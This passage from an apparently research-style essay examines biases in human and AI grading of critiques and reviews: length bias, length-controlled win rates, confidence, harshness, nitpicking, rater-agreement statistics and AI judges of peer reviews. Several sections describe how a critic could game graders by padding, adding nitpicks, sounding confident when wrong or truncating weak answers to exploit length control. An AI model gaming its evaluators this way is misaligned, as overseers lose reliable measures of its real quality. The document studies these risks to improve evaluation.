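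*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 preference comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. The preferred answers tended to be longer, but longer answers were not safer in general. Clinicians found accuracy failures in about 50% of ratings of long answers and 24% of ratings of short ones. Part of that gap may be because harder cases lead to longer answers.

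In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinicians had also rated both answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing:

| Features used to predict the choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer or sending the patient to a doctor | 0.0002 |
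| All of these | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that "surface" features matter slightly more than safety. The label is misleading because it includes completeness, which is more than presentation. An answer that leaves out a warning sign of a stroke is also less safe. The first two groups of features also overlap heavily, as the score for all the features together shows.

The paper's other figures are more favorable to preferences than its title suggests. In 39.0% of comparisons, clinicians rated the preferred answer as no more accurate than the other, but nearly all of these were ties. They rated it as less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. Leaving out the ties, they preferred the answer they had rated as more accurate about 97% of the time (61.0% out of 63.1%). This overstates how well preference tracks accuracy, since the same person gave both judgments and may have marked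 an answer as accurate because they liked it. The ties are also a problem because when two answers seem equally accurate, something else has to decide the preference, and length is an obvious candidate.

Non-experts may do worse. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji suggest scoring accuracy and other qualities separately, which made the AI models' evaluations more accurate but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. Scoring accuracy separately helps little if the rater cannot tell whether a claim is true.

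### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers who already have preference comparisons often adjust for length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used way to do this for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI grader compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The method estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length.

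The method fits a formula to the recorded preferences. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each instruction, it is

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φ × tanh(d)))

Here θ is the model's own advantage, d is the difference in length in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly the grader's choices follow length. Tanh flattens for large differences, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from 0 to 1,000. After estimating θ and φ, the program sets d to zero and recalculates the win rate.

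Suppose critic A's critiques are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the program estimates θ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the exponent is −(0.2 + 0.61), or −0.81, and the ordinary win rate is 69%. Setting d to zero leaves only θ, so the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

Length control makes a test harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the test's correlation with model rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't prove accuracy, because its voters may favour length too.

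*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, applied a similar adjustment to those human votes, controlling for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

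### What length control can wrongly remove

The formula adjusts for length whether or not the extra words are useful. Critic A's critiques might be longer because A repeats itself, or because A finds more bugs and explains each one. If graders respond equally strongly in both cases, the data look the same, and the method cuts the win rate from 69% to 55% in each. That correction is sensible if A repeats itself, but if A finds more bugs, it removes the advantage that the test should measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with real quality in ways their method does not account for.

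*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI grader preferred long answers partly because they contained more information. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But when the researchers copied an answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%, and padding answers with broad, unrelated details also lowered their win rate. The raters at NeurIPS were worse at discounting padding, although the padding they saw was less obvious than an answer copied three times.

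Adjusting for length may not work if one critic's critiques are always longer. In the original JudgmentBench comparisons, the better answer was almost always the longer one, so no formula could have reliably separated the effect of length from that of quality. To separate them, Yang and colleagues needed new answers with the lengths reversed. Someone comparing two critics should therefore check that each sometimes writes the longer critique before trusting a length-controlled win rate.

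A critic can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters and left only its best ones intact. The bad results then coincided with short answers, so the formula attributed them to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. A code reviewer that writes almost nothing about difficult code could benefit in the same way, because the formula would attribute its poor results to short reviews rather than missed bugs.

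*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, notes that corrections for length often overcorrect. It suggests letting length affect scores in general, but not so much that extra words make a wrong answer beat a right one. For critiques, a researcher could apply this by having experts count the correct and important items in each critique, then adding that count to the formula alongside length. If φ stays large, graders are probably rewarding words that add no criticism. If it drops towards zero, most of the apparent length bias was a preference for critiques that found more.

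Another option is to give all critics the same word limit, which removes the need to adjust for length. A critic that finds more serious faults in 200 words than another does has a real advantage. But the results then apply only to critiques of about that length.

### A test for length

The NeurIPS trial is easy to repeat on a smaller scale:

1. Choose at least ten critiques of different quality.
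2. Pad each one to two or three times its length by restating the task, quoting the work and repeating points already made.
3. Ask a second person to confirm that the padding contains no new criticism and no new reason for an old one.
4. Give each rater either the original or the padded version of a critique, chosen at random, and never both.
5. Calculate τ for the overall rating and for each separate question.

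By a standard formula, a test needs about 130 ratings, half for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one at NeurIPS. A smaller effect requires more ratings, over 500 if τ is 0.57.

If researchers already know which critique in each pair is better, for example because only one names a planted error, they can measure length bias without rewriting any critiques. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as a grader's accuracy when the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. A grader who is right 85% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 25 percentage points. One who always picks the longer critique has a bias of 100 points, and one who ignores length should score close to 0. The two sets of pairs need to be equally difficult. If the longer critiques are better because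 they find fatal errors, and the shorter ones are better only because they avoid one small false claim, the difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with length.

### Confidence

A critic can state the same criticism as a fact or as a suspicion, and raters may respond differently to each. For *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers, and found that people judged the assertive ones to be more factual than they were. The models are now old, but the finding is about human readers, and a confident tone may still sway them.

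Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025, in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging whether the answers were correct when the wording of the explanations reflected how sure the model was. Hedges can therefore help a rater if the critic uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

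Chen and colleagues' results suggest that raters do not punish every kind of caution. Caveats and warnings had almost no link with ratings (0.05 points per standard deviation), while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with a drop of 2.14 points. But a warning to consult a doctor is different from doubt about whether a claim is true, so this is only indirect evidence of how raters treat hedged criticism.

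None of these studies used critiques. The effect might be stronger for critiques, because a rater who cannot check a complaint about a proof has little else to judge it by. It might also be weaker, because researchers are used to reviewers who write "the authors may wish to consider" when they mean that something is wrong.

### Harshness

Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but cruel* (1983) is the classic study of harsh critics. According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two book reviews by the same *New York Times* reviewer. She had removed the reviewer's name and changed the wording to make a positive and a negative version of each excerpt. The students thought the writer of the negative versions was more intelligent and competent, but also less warm and more cruel.

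This is only limited evidence that harsh critiques get higher ratings. The students judged the reviewer, and someone can think a reviewer is clever without finding the review useful or correct. The students also had no way to check the review's claims against the book. Amabile acknowledges in her paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, that earlier research using other methods had produced apparently contradictory results.

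Later work supports part of the idea. *You want to appear competent?* (2009) reports that negative information about a group's warmth can make people think the group is more competent, and the reverse. But the study was about impressions of groups and did not involve criticism.

In the NeurIPS survey, none of the four groups of raters gave the highest ratings to the reviews that scored papers lowest, as would be expected if harshness made reviewers look good. Scores are an imperfect measure of tone, since a reviewer can reject a paper politely. Still, the survey asked about the quality of real reviews, so it is more relevant to grading critiques than a study of what students think of book reviewers. On present evidence, graders have more reason to worry about confidence than about harshness.

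### A test for confidence and harshness

To test whether raters reward confidence, a researcher writes each item in a plain and a hedged version, and uses both true and false claims. For the file-opening function described at the start, a true claim could be that the check "lets through" or "may let through" the path `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, and a false one that `os.path.abspath` "fails" or "may fail" on relative paths. Short hedges are best, because a long one such as "I could be mistaken, but it seems possible that" would also make the critique longer.

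Raters then score one version of each item. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7 for two imaginary graders.

| Version of the item | Grader who checks claims | Grader who goes by tone |
|---|---|---|
| True, plain | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| True, hedged | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| False, plain | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| False, hedged | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The test needs false items to distinguish the two graders. On true items, both would reasonably prefer the plain version, since a critic who is right may as well say so clearly. When the claim is false, the first grader rates the hedged version slightly higher because it is less misleading, while the second still rewards confidence.

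Real graders will usually fall between these two. The average gain from plain wording on false items is a useful summary. In the table, it is −0.5 for the first grader and +1.0 for the second. If it is clearly above zero, a critic could raise its ratings by sounding sure when it is wrong.

Harshness should be tested with its own pair of versions, because a critic can be harsh without being confident, or confident without being harsh. One version might read "this check needs fixing" and the other "this check is careless", which state the fault with equal confidence. The researcher should ask raters separately how competent the critic seems and how good the critique is, since Amabile's result concerns only the first question.

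### Nitpicking

Some raters may not realize that a complaint is trivial and may give credit for it. Others may see that it is trivial but still take a long list of complaints as a sign of careful work. Still others may dislike nitpicks and lower the rating. All of these raters could agree that a critique contains "many points", so a test has to measure both whether raters notice nitpicks and whether nitpicks change the overall rating.

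People notice nitpicks, as the complaints about the AI reviews at AAAI show. The lawyers, clinicians and chatbot users in the newer preference studies did not rate nitpicks separately, so their answers don't show whether raters reward nitpicking.

It is less clear that raters mark critiques down much for nitpicks. In the CriticGPT study, graders preferred the models' critiques despite their extra nitpicks, and the win rate did not rise when people removed some of them. Kim and colleagues also found that the top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewers differed little in how significant their points were.

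The evidence is therefore consistent with raters disliking nitpicks but giving them little weight compared with the number of real faults a critique finds. It gives less support to the idea that raters like trivial points for their own sake. All of this evidence is indirect, because the critiques with more nitpicks also found more bugs, and nobody in these studies added nitpicks to a critique while leaving the rest unchanged. The padding at NeurIPS raised ratings for coverage without adding any criticism, so a few true but trivial remarks could plausibly raise them too.

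### A test for nitpicking

An experiment needs three versions of each critique: the original, one with several true but trivial items, and one with neutral padding of the same length. Without the padded version, a researcher could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the average overall ratings are as follows:

| Version | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 |
| Original plus five nitpicks | 4.3 |
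| Original plus padding of equal length | 4.5 |

These raters like length more than they dislike nitpicks. Padding alone raises a critique's rating by 0.5 points, while adding nitpicks raises it by 0.3, which is 0.2 points less than padding. A critic trained on these ratings would still learn to add nitpicks, unless it found that padding raised its ratings more.

Raters should also say how far each critique dwells on trivial points. Together with the change in the overall rating, measured against the padded version, this answer helps to show what is going on:

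| Do raters report more nitpicking? | Change in overall rating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falls | They notice nitpicks and dislike them |
| Yes | Stays the same | They notice nitpicks but do not count them |
| Yes | Rises | They take nitpicks as a sign of careful work |
| No | Rises | They mistake nitpicks for real faults |

Averages can hide a split among raters. If added nitpicks lead half of them to raise their ratings by a point and the other half to lower theirs by a point, the average stays the same. Each rater should therefore grade several different critiques, some with added nitpicks and some without, so that the researcher can estimate each rater's reaction.

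The added items must be true and trivial. Authors and outsiders may disagree about what is trivial, so at least two people who know the subject should agree that each item meets both conditions before the experiment starts. In the file-opening example, "the function's name is vague" would probably pass, but "the function does not log failed attempts" might not, because some companies need such logs for security.

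A variant of the test keeps the same items but exaggerates their importance. For example, "The function's name is vague" becomes "Critical problem: the function's name is vague". The fault is still minor, so a grader who judges importance independently should rate the second version lower for overstating it. If the rating rises, the grader is accepting the critic's view of how serious the fault is. The researcher should also add the label to a few serious faults, because a grader who marks down every "critical" label may only dislike the word.

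## Measuring how far graders agree

Different graders often give the same critique different ratings. If they differ a lot, a critic's score depends heavily on who graded it. Peer review offers decades of evidence on such disagreement, first from reviewers who judged the same paper and more recently from people who rated the same review.

### Reviewers of the same work

A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the papers. It is 1 if reviewers always give a paper the same score and 0 if one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's.

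*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.34. About a third of the variation in ratings therefore came from differences between manuscripts, and the rest from disagreement between reviewers. Even this average may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues attribute that pattern to publication bias, since small studies seem to be published mainly when they report high agreement. Neither the academic field nor hiding the authors' names made a clear difference to agreement.

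Grant reviewers can agree even less. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. One of the researchers explained in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number. So two graders who agree about every item in a critique can still give it different overall ratings.

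One reason for the result may be that the applications were too similar. The agency had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Suppose the variance in quality between works is 1 and the variance due to reviewers is 2, which gives an ICC of 1/3. If the works are more alike and the variance in quality is only 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.25/2.25, or 0.11, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Likewise, an ICC from a mixture of excellent and terrible critiques will overstate how well graders can tell two good critics apart.

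Agreement is higher in some other settings. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found average ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how much they disagreed, so dropping a few erratic reviewers would not have raised agreement much.

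### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference tested how much disagreement affects decisions by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets of results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Committees made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
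| Expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The second and fourth rows describe the same disagreements. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers, only one committee accepted another 203, and neither accepted the remaining 580. The 203 split decisions are 23% of all papers. But the two committees together made 401 acceptances, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper. Graders can therefore agree on most papers and still disagree often about the less common verdict.

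The 23% figure also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without them, the rate is 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used simulations to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang checked the main version of the method against the 2021 experiment, it underestimated disagreement by about five percentage points.

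Reviewers agreed least about the best papers. One set of NeurIPS committees chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* describes a similar pattern in grant review, where pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top ones. Graders may likewise find it easier to reject a bad critique than to choose between two good ones.

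Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committees' leaders about the split decisions. In 48% of the answers, the leaders said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. They said the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) blame the inconsistency in 2014 on the subjectivity of reviewers' scores. Subjectivity can explain why two committees value the same idea differently, but overlooking an incorrect proof is a mistake.

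### People who grade reviews

Goldberg and colleagues measured how often people who rated reviews at NeurIPS 2022 agreed with each other. For pairs of raters who had rated the same two reviews, they checked whether both preferred the same one. Leaving out ties, the raters disagreed about 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they had been guessing. The rate was similar for overall quality and for each of the four narrower questions. Reviewers of papers at the 2016 conference had disagreed 25 to 30% of the time, so rating reviews seems to be about as inconsistent as rating papers.

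If two raters each independently picked the same favourite 82% of the time, their disagreement rate would be about 0.3 (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). That favourite could be the more accurate review or just the longer one.

The study also left out many ties, in which raters could not choose between the reviews. Ties made up 29% of the comparisons for overall quality and 37 to 40% for the other questions.

### How 86% agreement can look poor or excellent

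Graders who mark each item as correct or incorrect will sometimes agree by luck. Two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, correct for this with the same formula:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both measures are 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. They calculate chance agreement differently, and their results can be far apart.

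Suppose two graders check the same items:

| | Second grader: correct | Second grader: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: correct** | 82% | 7% |
| **First grader: incorrect** | 7% | 4% |

They agree on 82% + 4%, or 86%, of the items. Each calls 89% of the items correct and 11% incorrect.

For kappa, chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each handed out their usual share of verdicts at random. Both would say "correct" 0.89 × 0.89 of the time and "incorrect" 0.11 × 0.11 of the time, which adds up to 0.8042. So

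kappa = (0.86 − 0.8042) / (1 − 0.8042) = 0.28

For AC1 with two possible verdicts, chance agreement is twice the product of their average shares, 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.1958. So

AC1 = (0.86 − 0.1958) / (1 − 0.1958) = 0.83

Because nearly all the items are correct, kappa's starting point is 80% agreement, and only the last six percentage points count in the graders' favor. AC1's starting point is much lower. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that it can never exceed 50% and that it shrinks as one verdict becomes more common.

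The more useful statistic depends on what the grades are for. AC1 is high because a second grader would usually give the same verdict. Kappa is low because the graders often disagree about which items are wrong. When one calls an item incorrect, the other agrees in only 4 of 11 cases, or 36%. That matters to anyone counting a critic's false claims, however high AC1 is. The simplest solution is to publish the whole table, or at least the raw agreement and the 36%.

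The choice of statistic can change whether a review system looks reliable. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues, based partly on a statistic of the second kind, that peer review is more reliable than people think. However, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

### Which judgments are stable

The imaginary graders closely resemble the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study of AI and human reviews. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 items.

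| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues call the kappa for correctness "fair" and the AC1 "almost perfect", although both measure agreement in the same ratings. The labels come from a scale for kappa whose creators admitted it was arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the scale as inappropriate for AC1.

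The researchers conclude that judgments of correctness are largely stable and judgments of significance are the most subjective. Raw agreement and AC1 support this, but kappa is slightly higher for significance than for correctness. Much of the stability in correctness judgments comes from most items being correct. A critic's overall rate of correct items is therefore fairly safe to report from one expert's judgments, but an individual "incorrect" verdict needs a second opinion. For significance, even the overall rate could change noticeably with a different expert.

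Two scientists agreed on correctness about as often for AI items (87.6%) as for human items (84.7%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47 for AI items and only 0.12 for human items. If both scientists judged items incorrect equally often, these figures imply that a second scientist confirmed an "incorrect" verdict just over half the time for AI items and about a fifth of the time for human items. The AI reviewers' mistakes may have been more clear-cut, such as claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it.

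Graders also agree more easily about correctness when they have a specific claim to check. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, reviewers answered broad questions about manuscripts. They agreed 72% of the time about a paper's flow and structure, but only 52% about whether the statistics were appropriate and well described and 53% about whether the data supported the conclusions. The last two questions are also about correctness, but reviewers had to find any problems themselves. A grader who reads "the sample size in the second table is wrong" knows where to look. Similarly, CriticGPT's graders agreed more when they had a description of the planted bug.

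### How many graders are enough

Goldberg and colleagues' model of quality, leniency and noise also makes it possible to estimate how many ratings a review needs. If the variance in quality is 1, the variance in leniency is about 0.45 for raters other than authors, and the variance of the noise is 1.467. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the total variance that comes from quality:

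1 / (1 + 0.45 + 1.467) = 0.34

This happens to equal Bornmann and colleagues' average for reviews of manuscripts.

Averaging ratings from n different people divides the leniency and noise by n:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 1.917/n)

Three raters give a reliability of 0.61. Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes about eight raters, who give 0.81. It takes nine when the raters are authors, because their leniency varies more. The same calculation gives five for paper reviewers at NeurIPS 2014, because their leniency varied less and their scores were less noisy relative to the differences in quality between papers.

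Differences in leniency matter less when the same people rate all the critiques, because a harsh rater lowers every score by about the same amount. Six raters are then enough, since only noise remains. Preference comparisons have this advantage.

Some of the noise comes from graders changing their minds. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found that reviewers' scores were only moderately consistent when they scored the same material again two weeks later. Recruiting graders who are more careful may reduce this inconsistency but is unlikely to remove it.

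A dependable verdict on a single critique requires eight ratings, but a comparison of two critics over many works can use fewer per critique. Suppose a researcher can collect 800 ratings of one critic, each from a different person. Eight ratings for each of 100 critiques give the critic's average score a standard error of about 0.11, measured in standard deviations of quality. One rating for each of 800 critiques gives about 0.06. The second plan is nearly twice as precise because it also averages out the differences between easy and difficult works. A few critiques should still get two ratings so that the researcher can measure agreement.

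### Why agreement does not prove validity

Averaging removes errors that differ from grader to grader, but it keeps any bias they share. Suppose critique A deserves a rating of 4.0 and critique B deserves 4.3, but A is full of padding. Every grader gives A an extra 0.56 points, the average effect of padding in the NeurIPS trial, so A's expected rating is 4.56. With the amount of noise in Goldberg and colleagues' model, the worse critique would get the higher average rating:

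- 58% of the time with one grader
- 71% of the time with eight graders
- 98% of the time with 100 graders

When graders share a bias, adding more of them makes the wrong answer more certain. The variance model cannot detect this bias because it treats whatever raters have in common as quality. If all raters favour long reviews, the model counts length as part of quality, and the reliability of 0.34 overstates how well a rating reflects real quality.

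Discussion can also create agreement without making grades more accurate. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement among grant reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. If discussion had led each panel to the right answer, the panels should have come to agree more with each other. Researchers who let graders confer should therefore record everyone's grades first.

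### When critics repeat each other

Shared tendencies are a particular concern with AI critics. Kim and colleagues paired each item in one review with each item in another review of the same paper, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two items made the same criticism of the same thing. They estimate that about 21% of pairs from two different AI models did, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

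The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference, because the human reviews were longer. Two reviews with four items each form 16 pairs, so even if they make the same four points, only 25% of the pairs match. Two identical reviews with nine items each form 81 pairs, of which 11% match. At the average lengths in the study, the AI reviews reached almost 90% of the highest possible overlap and the human reviews about 30%. This calculation is rough, since lengths varied and one item can match several others, but the AI reviewers clearly repeated each other much more than the human reviewers did.

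Some of the repetition probably came from the prompt, which gave all three models the same five-item limit and ranked criteria. The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers had not tested GPT-5.4's judgments on pairs of human items.

Agreement among three AI critics is therefore much weaker evidence for a complaint than agreement among three independent experts. Even a match between an AI and a human reviewer was a weak sign of accuracy. Scientists judged 84.4% of the AI items that matched a human criticism to be correct, compared with 81.8% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

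### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers, including two cited by Bornmann and colleagues, see low agreement as healthy. John Bailar argued that too much agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. Liv Langfeldt argued that a panel whose members disagree may be highly competent because it represents many views of good research. An editor who picks a statistician and a heart specialist should expect different reports. In Hesselberg and colleagues' data, reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

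This argument is strongest for critics. In Kim and colleagues' study, only about a quarter of the items in one human's review had a counterpart in another human's review, yet scientists judged most human items correct. The reviewers had mostly found different problems, so an author learned more from reading several reviews than from one.

Graders judge the same item, so if one says a paper corrects for a known bias and another says it does not, at least one is wrong, and they can settle the matter by checking the paper. Disagreement about significance is harder to resolve. A security engineer and a designer may both understand a complaint about a login page and still disagree about how much it matters, because they care about different risks. Averaging "critical" and "trivial" into "moderate" would give a verdict that neither of them holds. Reporting security engineers' and designers' ratings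 separately is more informative, because readers can decide whose priorities match their own.

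## Using an AI model as the grader

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model receives one or more critiques, usually with a list of criteria and sometimes with the work being critiqued, and returns a score or picks the best critique. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their ratings. A model might finish the same ratings in less than a day and could repeat them the next day with different criteria.

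Using an AI model as the grader is already common. Li had two AI models search for studies of AI-written reviews, and they found about 20. Many used AI to judge the reviews, and only a handful asked authors or reviewers.

The drawback is that the critic and the grader may have been trained on similar text in similar ways. If so, the grader may favor the critic's style for reasons unrelated to accuracy and miss mistakes it would have made itself.

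### An AI judge for 134 pairs of reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used an AI grader to compare AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Reviewers had to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study covered all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026. Ten of them had two human reviews, for a total of 134.

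Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the paper and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer, as the judge. GPT-5.5 first looked at each paper alone and decided which of seven areas applied, so that reviews of a paper without figures would not be compared on "figures and tables". It then picked the better review overall and in each area, and scored both from 0 to 10. Every comparison ran twice with the order of the reviews swapped, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times, so a judge that always picked the first review would produce no winners.

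The table combines the main results with figures from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

| Check | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won with GPT-5.5 as judge (two had no consistent winner) | 132 | 0 |
| Choices by three former journal editors | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Claims that the manuscript contradicted | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

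The AI reviews had a win rate of 99.3%, counting the two undecided pairs as ties. They also cited no invented sources. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, so, if anything, he had a reason to hope the human reviews would do well.

### What a 99% win rate leaves open

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, considers it suspicious that the success rate is almost 100%, because effects in social research are rarely so clear. But a very consistent judge can turn a small difference into a near-perfect win rate. Suppose every AI review deserves 7.0 out of 10 and every human review 6.8. A judge that makes no random errors will prefer the AI review every time, while people whose ratings vary by a point or two will choose it only slightly more than half the time. The AI reviews would also win every time if they were always slightly longer and the judge always picked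 the longer text.

GPT-5.5 made its main overall choices from the two reviews alone, without the manuscript, so it could judge whether a claim sounded plausible but not whether it was true. King and Worthington therefore repeated the test with the manuscript included. The AI review again won at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and the human review never won.

This could mean that the AI reviews were better and reading the papers confirmed it, or that GPT-5.5 made little use of the manuscripts. A researcher could test this by adding to some of the reviews a false claim that only a reader of the manuscript could detect. If the judge marked those reviews down only when it had the manuscript, it was checking the reviews against the manuscript.

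The editors' choices are the best evidence that the result does not depend on an AI judge. The editors worked independently, and they did not know that one review in each pair came from a model, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026). If their 30 judgments are treated as independent, 26 wins give a win rate of 87%, with a margin of error from about 70% to 95%. But the judgments covered only ten randomly chosen pairs. If the editors tended to agree about each pair, the evidence is closer to that from ten judgments, and the margin widens to between 56% and 97%.

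The editors had not read the manuscripts either, which Li objects to. Erz also reports concerns from readers of the paper's appendix that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, that nearly all the papers were quantitative, and that a model had drawn up the areas of comparison. The model's role matters less for the overall verdict than for the verdicts on separate areas, and King and Worthington had people check the areas. They address the problem of unread manuscripts with the audit of claims.

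### Whether models favour text by models

Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between options, such as products or academic papers, tended to favour those described by a language model. Using judges from another company, as King and Worthington did, stops a model from favouring its own writing but doesn't remove a general preference for AI prose.

King and Worthington tested for that preference by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and repeating the comparison. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, and also kept it when the comparison included only reviews of similar length. Style and length alone therefore cannot explain the result.

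An AI judge may also favour criticisms it would generate itself, such as a request for another robustness check, over a remark that the paper's question is uninteresting. Rewriting the reviews would not reveal this bias, because it changes their wording but keeps the same criticisms. Matching reviews for length would not reveal it either. Detecting it would require comparing the judge's preferences with those of people who know the subject and have read the paper.

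### Two opposite results on accuracy

King and Worthington found that AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as human reviews. But in Kim and colleagues' study, the top-rated human reviewer was correct more often than any of the three AI reviewers.

| Study | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 7.7% (top-rated) and 20.9% (lowest-rated) | 13.8 to 18.1% |
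| King and Worthington | 15.9% | 5.5% |

The human figures are compatible. Kim and colleagues had scientists check all the criticisms and then pick the best of up to three reviewers, while King and Worthington included every reviewer. King and Worthington's human error rate falls between those of Kim and colleagues' best and worst reviewers, which is about what one would expect from such a group. The AI figure, however, changed from at least 13.8% to 5.5%.

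Part of the change is probably real progress. Kim and colleagues tested models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, while King and Worthington used the later Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The number of criticisms is unlikely to explain the change. The five-item limit in Kim and colleagues' study should, if anything, have kept their AI reviewers' error rate low. In the Harvard audit, AI reviews contained about eight claims each and human reviews about seven.

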